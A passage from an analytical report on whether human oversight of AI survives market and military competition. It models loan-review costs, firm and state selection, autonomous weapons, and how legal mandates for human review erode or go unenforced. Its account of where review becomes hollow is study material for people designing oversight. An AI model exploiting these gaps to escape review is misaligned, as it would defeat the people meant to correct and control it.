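People also make agents more productive by helping them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. An organisation that removed people would have lost some of those successes. But the agents' success rate was rising at most levels of difficulty. At Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session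 fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

A researcher who intervenes in this way may only be supplying a missing file, which is not necessarily oversight. Researchers are also spreading their attention over more agent work. By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. Even if its researchers had done nothing but watch their agents, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

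### Whether cheaper review is still review

If a person has to examine every decision from scratch, oversight gets relatively more expensive as AI gets faster and cheaper. Organisations can avoid this by changing what people examine. The table compares four ways of doing so for a lender that makes 10,000 loans a year.

| What the officers do | Wage cost per loan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decide every loan | $600 | Cost and delay |
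| Decide the one loan in ten that the AI refers to them | $60 | They never see errors that the AI doesn't recognise as doubtful |
| Recheck 300 loans chosen at random | $18 | They find errors only after the lender has paid out the money |
| Spend two minutes on every file | $2 | They catch almost nothing |

AI-assisted review can save a lot of work when the AI does the routine part well. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, researchers used a language model to help identify reports of cancer trials and had people check part of its work. About 80% fewer articles needed manual labelling, and accuracy stayed high. The loan officer could similarly save time if the AI gathered the documents and pointed out inconsistencies. But she would then rely on the AI to choose what she saw and might miss whatever it left out.

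Review by exception depends on the AI detecting its own uncertainty. Claude Code offers some evidence that AI can do this. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that it may not have stopped at the right moments. Competition could also erode this oversight without anyone deciding to end it. Each referral costs the lender $600, so a model that refers 5% of loans appears more profitable than one that refers 10%, until loans it should have referred default.

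Human oversight does not have to cost more as an AI makes more decisions, because people can check a random sample of them. If the AI makes a particular mistake in 1% of loans, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example, whether the lender makes 10,000 loans or 10 million. The cost of the officers per loan therefore falls as the lender makes more loans, and would be less than two cents at 10 million.

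Sampling works less well as errors become rarer or harder to recognise. To find a mistake that affects one loan in 10,000, the lender would need to sample about 30,000 files. If officers recognised errors only as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would need to check about 2,200 files instead of 300 to find the more common mistake. Sampling also leaves people with less power. Officers can discover that the AI is treating self-employed people badly and have it corrected, but by then the applicants it has already refused may have closed their businesses.

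Shu and Wei would keep humans in charge of decisions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of agent actions as apparently irreversible, so people might need to review few of them. But that figure treats each action separately, and several reversible steps can lead to a result that nobody can undo. The risk of a rare failure also grows with the number of actions. If each action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one such harm is 1% over 1,000 actions and 63% over 100,000. An organisation that relaxed its checks because each action seemed safe could still be taking a large risk.

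### How to measure the trend

A lender could test whether oversight is becoming more expensive by randomly assigning loan applications to the AI alone or to the AI with an officer's review. It would record the officers' hours, the applicants who withdrew, and the errors officers caught and those they introduced, then follow the loans until borrowers repaid or defaulted. Repeating the trial with each generation of AI would show how the net cost of review changed. Some decisions, such as those where the law requires a human, would have to be left out.

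The lender would also need to plant known errors in some files to tell whether review had become cheaper because officers were working more efficiently or because they had stopped reading. If the net cost stayed level over several generations while officers kept catching the planted errors, that would show that greater AI capability need not make oversight more expensive. If officers caught fewer and fewer of them at the same cost, the lender would still have a review process but would be losing real oversight.

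Such trials become harder as AI improves. Suppose 4% of the loans that the AI approves alone go bad, and an officer's review reduces this to 3%. The lender would need about 5,300 loans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a better AI cut both rates to a tenth, the lender would need about 55,000 in each group. The loans take three years to repay, and several newer models could come out in that time. In a five-year transition, lenders might have to decide whether to keep their officers before the first useful results arrived. A forty-year transition would leave time for many trials.

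## How strongly markets weed out firms

A lender that never runs such a trial can still lose market share if its officers cost more than they save. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whether their managers are clever, foolish or lucky, and even if those managers have no idea why their firm makes money.

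Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only cars still moving are on that road, though none of the drivers knew where the petrol was. In his business example, wages rise and every employer tells a survey that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to employ fewer people for each machine now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers. A survey of lenders about human oversight could mislead in the same way. Every director might truthfully report no change at their own firm, while lenders that never had loan officers made a growing share of the loans.

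To survive, firms only need to do better than their actual rivals, not make the largest possible profit. In Alchian's comparison, the fastest runner in a race wins "even if all the competitors loaf". So loan officers can be expensive without endangering any lender, as long as every lender employs them.

A firm's long survival is also weak evidence that its methods work. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. Similarly, if a bank has employed loan officers for a century, they may not have helped it survive.

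Alchian wrote that different firms would come to dominate if new conditions lasted "very long", but he did not estimate how fast this would happen.

### Survival and growth in practice

Competition does not quickly remove inefficient firms, because if it did, those left in an industry would be about equally efficient. In the average US manufacturing industry, a plant near the top (the 90th percentile) makes 1.92 times as much as a plant near the bottom (the 10th percentile) from the same measured inputs, according to *What Determines Productivity?*, a survey of the research by Syverson (2010). In China and India, the ratio is more than five to one. These gaps shrink but last, and a plant that is 20% ahead of its industry one year is typically still 12–16% ahead the next.

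Syverson reports that researchers find that more productive firms are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry they examine. But most of them measure output by revenue, since few datasets record quantities. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, chose industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so revenue understated their efficiency. High revenue could also reflect strong demand rather than efficiency. Earlier researchers had mixed the two, and so underestimated how much each affects survival.

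A lender can therefore survive with an expensive practice if borrowers like it enough. If borrowers pay a higher rate to deal with a person, the lender that keeps human oversight might even appear more productive than its rival in revenue data, though it uses far more labour per loan.

Profit is a poor guide to which young firms grow. In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) followed a representative sample of independent US businesses for their first eight years, starting in 2004. More productive businesses were more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the variation in which ones closed. Profitability had no significant effect on survival and hardly any on growth. The paper cites similar results on growth for established manufacturers in China, France and Italy.

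This is a problem for the example of the two lenders, which assumes that extra profit becomes new lending. Real owners may take the profit as dividends or not want to expand. However, capital rules may make a bank's growth depend more on its profits than other firms' growth does.

The most useful evidence on established firms comes from *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015), which compared output per worker with sales growth at 36,144 manufacturers with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, the UK and the US between 2000 and 2007. In the median industry, productivity explained 19% of the variance in growth in France, 18% in Germany, 15% in the US and 14% in the UK. With averages over about four years, used to smooth out good and bad years, it explained 10–15%. Dosi and colleagues thought the most likely flaws in their method would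 exaggerate the link. They also found no sign that selection was stronger in the US and UK, despite those countries' reputation for freer markets.

Nearly all of this explanatory power came from changes in productivity. Firms tended to gain sales in years when their productivity rose relative to their rivals', but firms that were consistently more productive hardly grew faster than less productive ones. Dosi and colleagues suggest that this is because an industry contains several separate markets. A Fiat 500 does not compete with a Ferrari, so the difference in productivity between their makers has little effect on the sales of either. But each maker gains on its direct rivals when it improves.

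The link has also weakened in the US. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) found that jobs now move between businesses more slowly because a rise in a business's productivity leads to less hiring than it used to. Shocks to individual businesses had become more varied, which by itself should have moved more jobs. In the working-paper version (2018), they reported that after 2000, young high-tech firms' response to productivity changes was only half its 1990s peak in manufacturing, and two thirds across the economy.

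If overseen firms' disadvantage depended on the same response, *s* would be smaller now than a generation ago. However, hiring may be the wrong measure, because a firm that expands by running more AI could double its sales without adding jobs, and employment data would show no response.

### Change within firms and movement between them

An industry can become more productive because its firms improve or because business moves to the better ones. Economists separate the two with a formula close to the Price equation. Dosi and colleagues write the change in an industry's productivity over a year as:

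ΔΠ = Σ s̄ᵢ Δπᵢ + Σ Δsᵢ π̄ᵢ

Here πᵢ is the productivity of firm *i*, sᵢ is its share of the industry's workers (not selection strength), and a bar means the average of the two years. The first sum, the "within" part, adds up each firm's own improvement. The second, the "between" part, is positive when workers move to firms more productive than average.

Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers, producing 100 and 150 units per worker. The following year, each firm's output rises by 10 units per worker, and the better firm's share of workers rises to 52%. The industry's average rises from 125 to 136 units per worker. Of these 11 units, 10 come from the firms' own improvement and one from the shift of workers to the better firm, so the between part is about 9% of the gain.

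That was also the median for US industries in the study. The median was 10% in France, 6% in the UK and −1% in Germany, where workers in many industries moved towards less productive firms.

These percentages probably understate selection somewhat. They leave out firms that open or close, because a closure looks the same as a missing record in the data. Syverson describes the shift of activity towards more productive businesses as substantial once researchers count openings and closures. Shares of workers could also be misleading when firms automate. If the automated lender dismissed most of its staff while lending more, its share of workers would fall, and the formula would show the industry moving away from its most productive lender.

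Even so, most of the measured change happened inside firms that stayed in business. If human oversight followed the same pattern, it would disappear mainly because firms copied others that had dropped it, and few firms with human oversight would have to close or even shrink.

Productivity is an imperfect guide to oversight, because firms also raise productivity by training staff and buying machines. Both take longer than a board's decision to drop oversight, so imitation could matter even more for oversight than for productivity in general.

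Alchian argued that managers rarely know which of their actions will be profitable, so they copy whatever successful firms have in common. He thought many business conventions, such as standard mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets, began this way. Following convention also protects managers from blame, because a failed experiment of their own would look inexcusable.

Convention could therefore preserve oversight for a while and later speed up its removal. While most lenders employ loan officers, a director who dismisses them takes a personal risk. Once the most admired lenders have dismissed theirs, a director who keeps them takes the risk instead. Other lenders could then follow without any evidence that loan officers were a waste of money.

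### What firms did in 2026

Recent surveys are consistent with rapid imitation, at least in adopting AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of respondents who saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Selection could not have produced this increase. By the log-odds formula, a rise from 27% to 40% in a year would take a selection strength of 59%, about twelve times the gap between the two lenders. A survey that gives each company equal weight would also count only how many companies used agents, not how much those companies grew. Nearly all of the change must have come from companies deciding to use agents, or from differences in who answered the survey.

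In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). Selection would have needed a strength of about 38% a year to produce that rise.

The share of firms reporting higher or lower profits hasn't changed, so many firms seem to be adopting agents because they expect them to raise profits or because other firms are adopting them. Alchian would have predicted this where nobody can be sure what works. But firms that copy others without evidence can also reverse course without it, and some may drop agents if profits don't appear.

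Neither survey measures human oversight. A company can use agents throughout its business and still have staff check everything the agents do, so rising adoption shows how fast firms can change their practices, not that they are removing people from decisions.

### A rough value for *s*

The study of 36,144 manufacturers gives a rough estimate of how strongly markets favor more productive firms. In the median industry, a firm that was 1% more productive in a given year grew about 0.2 percentage points more that year. But being 1% more productive the year before reduced growth by about the same amount.

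Suppose that dropping oversight makes a lender 20% more productive. In the first year, it grows nearly four percentage points faster than a rival that keeps oversight. In the second year, it is still 20% more productive, but the two effects cancel out and both lenders grow at the same rate. The lender therefore gains market share only once, and a forty-year transition would harm overseen lenders no more than a ten-year one unless the productivity gap kept widening. If the gap widened by 10% a year, *s* would be about 2% a year.

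However, a small effect that recurs every year could easily go unnoticed in these data. The standard deviation of firms' annual growth is about 20% in France and 40% in the UK. If half of all firms kept oversight and grew five points a year more slowly than the rest, that gap would explain only 1.6% of the variance in growth in France and 0.4% in the UK. Economists would reasonably call that close to nothing, but the same five-point gap cut the overseen lender's share from a half to a fifth in thirty years.

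If the level of productivity really explains 1% of the variance in growth, then *s* is about 0.05 times the natural logarithm of the productivity ratio, given the spread of productivity in the same data. The table compares the two possibilities, each starting from an overseen share of 90%.

| Productivity without oversight, relative to overseen firms | Overseen share after 10 or 30 years, if only changes in productivity matter | Yearly *s*, if the level matters slightly | Share after 10 years, if so | Share after 30 years, if so |
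|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 90% | 0.9% | 89% | 87% |
| 2 times | 89% | 3.5% | 86% | 76% |
| 10 times | 85% | 11.5% | 74% | 22% |

The middle row is close to the gap between good and bad plants in US manufacturing. For firms that far apart, a lasting *s* could plausibly be anything from zero to about 3.5% a year, and the upper figure depends on the assumed 1%. Duration makes no difference if *s* is zero and a moderate difference if it is near 3.5%. The last row is more speculative because its gap is much larger than economists normally find within an industry in rich countries.

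The range may need to be wider still. The data come from factories before the 2008 financial crisis and omit openings and closures. Including them would raise *s*. However, output per worker rises automatically when a firm dismisses staff, even if it spends all the savings on AI. A firm could then look twice as productive as its rival with hardly any cost advantage, and *s* would be much smaller than the table implies.

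### How AI could strengthen or weaken selection

Dosi and colleagues suspect that a firm's growth depends heavily on its know-how, routines and culture, which change slowly and differ from firm to firm. This makes a firm's success hard to repeat as it expands. A bank that opens its fiftieth branch has to find a manager and teach new staff how the other forty-nine work, and the new branch may lack some of what made the others good.

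An AI-run lender could instead start another copy of the system that runs its best branch, with the same instructions and the same records of past loans. It could also expand without hiring, since it would need only more capital, customers and computing power. A lender whose human officers spend ten hours on each loan needs about 100 of them to make 17,000 loans a year, and it would have to recruit and train 100 more to double its lending. If recruitment and training are what stop productive firms from growing today, *s* could be several times larger among firms that don't depend on them.

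Exact copying has disadvantages too. If the original misjudges farmers, every copy does, and the lender could lose money in fifty towns at once. Alchian pointed out that firms often innovate by accident, when they copy a rival imperfectly and the difference happens to help. Exact copying prevents these accidents, so the market would have fewer differences to select from in an industry full of exact copies.

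Who owns the system also matters. If a software company offers the same loan-approval AI to every lender, no lender that uses it has a lasting advantage over the others that do, and lenders that still use human oversight can catch up by buying it. Selection would then be weaker, but oversight could disappear sooner, because the supplier has a strong incentive to help its customers copy each other. If one lender builds the system and keeps it secret, rivals can't copy it and would gradually lose ground.

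Several common features of markets weaken selection. In the study of new US businesses, Dosi and colleagues found selection stronger in services and low-tech industries, and weaker where a few firms dominate. Lending is a service, but in many countries a few banks do most of it. A bank with little competition can use its higher profits to pay for loan officers. A new lender may also need a licence, so an efficient AI-run firm could wait years to enter the market. Customers often stay with a bank out of habit, which protects inefficient banks.

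Small firms have less of this protection. Dosi and colleagues compared manufacturers with fewer than 250 employees to larger ones. Shifts in activity between firms accounted for a larger part of productivity growth among the smaller manufacturers in 18 of the 20 British industries they could compare, and in 10 of 11 American ones. The pattern was much weaker in France and Germany. Small lenders that keep their loan officers might therefore lose ground first, while the large banks that make most of the loans feel little pressure.

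### Evidence that overseen firms are losing ground

Adoption surveys don't record what happens to firms that keep human oversight, so they can't show whether those firms are shrinking relative to their competitors. Repeated surveys of the same firms, the method that Holm and colleagues describe, could show this if researchers compared only firms that compete for the same customers. A lender to farmers, for example, would not be compared with one that finances shops. Sales would be a better measure than jobs.

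The Census Bureau already asks businesses about AI. If it also asked whether staff can change or refuse the AI's decisions, researchers could estimate *s* directly by linking the answers to later sales and closures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a growth gap of two points in one year, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 1,600 firms in each group if growth varied as much across firms as in France, and about 6,300 if it varied as much as in the UK. A national survey could include that many firms, but a study of one country's banks could not.

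Researchers would also need to know when each firm dropped its oversight. If most did so after two or three years of falling market share, competition would be forcing them to drop it, and *s* would help to predict when others would follow. If most did so while their sales were still growing, they would be acting out of fear or following a trend, and even an accurate estimate of *s* would be little help in predicting how long oversight would probably last.

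## How strongly rivalry weeds out states

States can also keep expensive practices, but rivals can conquer those states as well as outgrow them. Europe had more than 1,000 independent political units around the year 1000, including kingdoms, city-states and lands ruled by the church, and about 30 in the twentieth century. The review essay *Millennium of European State Formation* compares this decline to natural selection, in which the states that survived could both raise money and use force.

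The essay discusses the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly, whose best-known book on the subject is *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). "War makes states", Tilly wrote in a working paper. Rulers who wanted to fight needed taxes and loans, and their efforts to raise this money produced national states that none of them had planned. Duck of Minerva, an academic blog, warns against reducing the book to "more war, more state", because Tilly also wanted to explain why European states took such different forms before they converged.

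The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a more general argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No higher authority protects states from each other. Adambrown.info's reading notes, *Waltz Theory of International Politics*, quote him as saying that some states put survival ahead of other goals and pursue it fairly efficiently. The others then have to keep up. Waltz expected this pressure to make states more alike, but he also observed that states die much less often than firms do.

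Rivalry between states, like rivalry between firms, can remove a practice through selection or imitation. Suppose a state keeps officers in charge of its air defences while its neighbour lets AI decide when to fire. If the neighbour conquers the state, the officers' role ends along with it. The role also ends if the government copies its neighbour for fear of conquest, but in that case the state survives.

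### How often states die

Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, says state death occurs when a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. This can happen without a change of borders, so Fazal counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as state deaths. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. Nearly half the countries on an 1816 map no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of Fazal's book *State Death*.

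The world then had roughly 65 states, about a third as many as now, so each had about a 0.5% chance of dying in a given year. Rates in European history are similar. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) puts the number of states in Europe at 80 to 500 in 1490, depending on the definition of a state, and about 30 in 1890.

| Period | Yearly rate of disappearance | Share gone after 10 years | Share gone after 40 years |
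|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, about 1000 to the twentieth century | 0.4% | 3% | 13% |
| Europe, 1490–1890, lowest starting count | 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| Europe, 1490–1890, highest starting count | 0.7% | 7% | 25% |
| World, 1816–1945 | 0.5% | 5% | 19% |

The European rates count states lost minus new states, so the true death rates were probably higher. Even so, they are far below the gap of five percentage points a year between the two lenders. Selection also depends on which states die. Suppose 90% of the 65 states had kept human oversight, and only those states died. After forty years, about 13 would be gone, and 87% of the rest would still keep human oversight.

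In practice, the states that died were not so consistently the ones with inefficient governments. In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) statistically related the timing of state deaths to each state's circumstances. States caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, while the link between power and survival was tenuous. Each rival feared that the other would take the country between them, and neither could convincingly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland in this way between 1772 and 1795. Poland's location would have put it at risk even if its government had made decisions faster.

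In *How States Die*, Lemke defines states more broadly, including groups that control territory and people but lack diplomatic recognition. With many more cases to study, Lemke also finds that state strength is unrelated to state death and that winning conflicts is not associated with longer survival. Losing conflicts does raise the risk of death, according to a summary by PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo.

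If strength barely affects survival, a state that makes its army stronger by removing people from decisions gains little protection, and the deaths of states could do almost nothing to weed out human oversight. However, weak states may survive by finding allies or avoiding fights, which would hide some of the benefit of strength. A state that fell far enough behind to lose a war would still be in danger.

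### Weak states that survive

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and had an interest in enforcing. Nuclear weapons also made great powers more careful, and trade let them get other countries' resources without taking their land.

War itself may not have become rarer. According to a book review published by ISSF, a forum on international security, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller concludes that the frequency of wars between states has stayed about the same since 1816, apart from limited exceptions such as Western Europe after 1945. States still compete repeatedly, but the losing state now usually survives.

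Governments with secure borders can neglect work that rivalry would once have forced them to do. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for about three decades, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he did not need a strong army to defend his borders. A state that spends too much on human tax inspectors is in far less trouble than Zaire was, so it could probably survive a forty-year transition.

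A country that keeps people in charge might still lose influence, even if it survives. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps people in charge of most public decisions and grows by 2% a year, while the other grows by 4%. The slower country's share of their combined output falls from 50% to 45% in ten years and to about 32% in forty. As with the two lenders, this is selection even though neither country collapses. But few public decisions affect growth that much, and a country could automate its factories while keeping human judges and generals.

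The norm against conquest may also weaken. *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal 2025) describes it as crumbling and calls Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine the worst recent violation. If states died at the 1816–1945 rate, each would have a 19% chance of dying within forty years. Some might later return, as about half the states that died violently after 1816 did, often because their people resisted, though Poland took more than a century.

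### Fear of falling behind

States can change their practices long before anyone attacks them. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested whether countries adopt technology faster when power is spread more evenly among them. They expected an even spread to make disputes more likely, because a country is less likely to back down from an opponent of similar strength.

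They assembled more than 90,000 yearly observations of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. For each country and technology, they measured how fast use per person grew. They measured a state's power by its average share of six world totals: population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel production, and energy use. If πᵢ is that share for state *i* and there are *n* states, the concentration of power is:

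√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

In a world of four states, concentration would be zero if all had equal power and 0.6 if one had 70% of the power and the others had 10% each. In the real world, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

A one-standard-deviation fall in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use from 4.26% to 5.6%. Use per person doubles in about 16 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. The relationship became about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

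They explain the pattern with a model of a government under pressure from both sides. Firms that would lose from a new technology offer the government money or votes to block it, and consumers who would gain offer their own support to let it in. The government chooses a level of support for the technology, *x*, that maximises:

3V(x, τ) + f(x) + c(x)

Here *f* is the firms' gain from the technology, which falls as *x* rises, and *c* is the consumers' gain, which rises with *x*. *V* is the country's expected result in disputes with other states, which improves with *x*. *V* counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. The competitiveness of the international system, τ, is the chance of a dispute divided by how widely states differ in strength. When τ rises, strength abroad is worth more to everyone, so the firms oppose the technology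 less and the government supports it more.

Officials who would lose their jobs to AI are in the same position as the firms in this model. In a calm period, their unions might persuade the government to keep them. When the government expects a confrontation, it has more reason to overrule the unions, and the officials may resist less because they also fear defeat.

Swedish railways are a historical example of rivalry between states changing policy in a country that was not under attack. By 1853, parliament had been rejecting proposals for state funding for more than 25 years, and private attempts had failed. Then the Crimean War broke out between Russia and an alliance that included Britain and France. Members of parliament worried about what the war might lead to, and they soon voted for large public investments in railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared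 railways to fortifications. People had known for years that trains could carry troops, so the change came from the new sense of danger.

The statistical evidence has weaknesses. All the countries share one international system, so the 188 years of data include only a few separate periods of high and low concentration. Industrial technology also helps make states powerful, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Milner and Solstad got similar results when they removed steel and energy from their measure of power, and when they left each country out of the measure used to predict its own behaviour.

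A bigger difficulty in applying the study to human oversight is that states can adopt a technology without removing people. Swedish railways, for example, needed drivers and signalmen. The study supports the claim that fear of rivals speeds up adoption and weakens domestic opposition, but whether a government also removes people from decisions depends on how much it thinks they slow those decisions or make them less accurate.

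Fear also varies from decade to decade. Milner and Solstad suggest that leading states can restrict a technology more easily when they hold most of the power, as when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. If two countries dominate advanced AI, they may find it easier than six would to agree on keeping people in charge.

### Weapons over thousands of years

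Over a much longer period, military technology has spread across most of the world. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) studied 373 societies in 35 small regions over almost 10,000 years. For each region and century, they recorded which of 46 kinds of military equipment societies used, including crossbows, chain mail and fortifications. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted more advanced equipment in the next.

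The best predictors, apart from what a region already had, were world population, closeness to the Silk Routes, cultural similarity to well-armed societies, and the spread of iron and cavalry. A society's size and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. This fits military-economic adaptationism, the theory that local differences matter little in the long run. Farming societies threatened by horsemen from the steppe had to find defences and often took up cavalry themselves.

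Regions increasingly used the same weapons. Turchin and colleagues can't yet say how much of this came from imitation and how much from conquest.

The time scale also makes the result hard to apply to AI. Cavalry took many centuries to spread, and the study has only one measurement per century, so a ten-year transition and a forty-year one would both fit between two measurements. Some societies also lost technologies for a time. The study gives good reason to doubt that a practice that puts a society at a military disadvantage could survive for a thousand years, but almost no evidence about whether it could survive for forty. Milner and Solstad's data are more relevant, because use of the technologies they studied could double within a twenty-year transition.

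### People in decisions about force

Rivalry is likely to put the most pressure on human oversight in military decisions. US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. The directive that the Defense Department reissued in January 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most weapons that would select and attack targets on their own. The deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need, so the policy gives the least protection when the government is most afraid of falling behind.

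In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree on a way to verify this. Keeping the commitment may not put either country at much of a disadvantage, because a country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to decide within seconds, and a mistaken launch would be catastrophic for both sides.

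Agreement is harder to reach on conventional weapons, where a faster decision can win a battle. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The expert group running the talks works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its task was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even if the conference accepted them, states would still have to negotiate and join any binding treaty.

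In the war in Ukraine, the human role in some drone attacks has shrunk for practical reasons. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so some drones can lock on to a target the operator has chosen and finish the attack after losing the link. A person still selects the target, but can no longer call off the attack in the last seconds if a civilian appears.

Suppose jamming cuts the link to 600 of every 1,000 drones just before they arrive, so that those 600 miss and the other 400 hit. If software can guide half of the 600 to their targets, the number of hits rises to 700. A commander who saw that result would adopt the software without waiting for slower rivals to lose the war. But both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't cut. The cable adds weight and can snag, but it leaves the operator in control until impact. Armies are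 under pressure to hit their targets, and they will keep a person involved if engineers can make that equally effective.

Governments can also press the companies that supply their AI. In early 2026, the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the department, which it said included similar protections.

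The dispute showed that a government can punish a supplier for a restriction even if it has lost nothing to a foreign rival. It did not show that the military wanted to remove people from targeting immediately. The department objected to a private company setting limits on lawful military operations, and one can hold that view while supporting human oversight. Anthropic also argued that existing AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That argument weakens as AI improves, so a longer transition would not preserve this limit unless the company had other reasons to keep it.

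### How the pressure changes with time

States die too rarely, and for reasons too loosely connected to efficiency, for their deaths to remove much human oversight in ten or even forty years. That could change if conquest became common again, or if AI gave some armies an advantage too large for others to resist. Otherwise, rivalry affects oversight mainly through fear and what governments buy.

A longer transition leaves more time for a war scare. The great powers of Europe were at peace with each other for forty years, then fought four wars in fifteen years, starting with the Crimean War. A ten-year transition that began in 1820 would have ended long before that war, but a forty-year transition would have run into it. The effects of a scare can also outlast it. Sweden went on building railways after the Crimean War ended, and in the early 1870s it spent almost 15% of government revenue on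 them.

But a short transition could be more frightening while it lasted. In 1931, Joseph Stalin said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or "go under". If a rival's AI could make an army obsolete within a year, a government might remove its officers from decisions at the first sign that it was falling behind. With slower progress, the government could wait for tests or try to negotiate.

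An army decides how much control to leave to people when it designs or buys a weapon. Purchases depend more on new technology than on how much time has passed, so slower AI development should postpone some of these decisions. During a war, however, soldiers and engineers can change a drone's software in weeks. A human role that lasted through decades of peacetime budgets could then disappear before parliament had time to debate the change.

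## Whether laws can keep a costly human role alive for decades

A mandate can stop competition from removing human oversight if breaking the law costs more than obeying it. Suppose dropping oversight saves a firm 5% of its operating costs, and inspectors catch one violation in five. If firms keep the saving even when caught, the penalty must exceed 25% of operating costs. With a lower penalty, firms that break the law will still grow faster on average than those that obey it, though by less than they would with no penalty.

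In the example of the two lenders, dropping the loan officers saves about $10 million a year on $1 billion of loans. With the same chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $50 million, or half the lender's capital, to deter this. A regulator might hesitate to impose such a fine, because a bank that loses half its capital may have to stop lending.

The chance of catching a violation depends on what the law requires. An inspector can count the people in a locomotive in seconds, but would have to plant errors or conduct long interviews to find out whether a loan officer really considered an application. The detection rates below are invented, and the saving is again 5% of costs.

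| What the law requires | Violations that inspectors catch | Penalty needed, as a share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|
| A person in the room | 90% | 5.6% |
| A written review of each decision | 20% | 25% |
| A real judgement by someone free to refuse | 2% | 250% |

A penalty of 250% would bankrupt most firms, so courts would rarely impose it. Lawmakers who want an enforceable rule therefore have a reason to require that a person be present but leave that person's power vague.

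The saving from removing the human role is likely to grow as technology improves. If it starts at 2% of costs and rises by a tenth each year, it reaches 5% after ln(2.5)/ln(1.1), or 9.6 years. A rule with a fixed expected penalty of 5% of costs would therefore fail after about ten years, even if inspectors stayed just as diligent. Doubling the expected penalty would gain about seven more years. Lawmakers could instead set the fine at six times whatever the firm had saved. If inspectors still caught one violation in five, breaking the law would cost 1.2 times the saving on average, however large the saving became.

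A fixed penalty would work for longer if AI developed more slowly. If the saving took four years to grow as much as it otherwise would in one, the penalty would work for about 38 years. But it would still fail at the same level of AI capability, so it would work for the same fraction of a forty-year transition as of a ten-year one.

### The risk of repeal

The risk of repeal depends more on how much time passes, because each election and budget gives opponents another chance. If that risk is a constant 3% a year, as in the earlier treaty example, a law's chance of lasting *T* years is e^(−0.03*T*), or 41% for thirty years.

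If business would move to any place without the mandate, several jurisdictions may have to keep it at the same time. With five jurisdictions and independent risks, the chance that all of them keep it for thirty years is 0.41⁵, or about 1%. The last row of the table instead assumes that 2 percentage points of each jurisdiction's yearly risk come from events that would end all five laws together, and 1 point from events in that jurisdiction alone.

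| | 10 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law survives | 74% | 41% | 30% |
| All five survive, independent risks | 22% | 1% | 0.2% |
| All five survive, partly shared risks | 50% | 12% | 6% |

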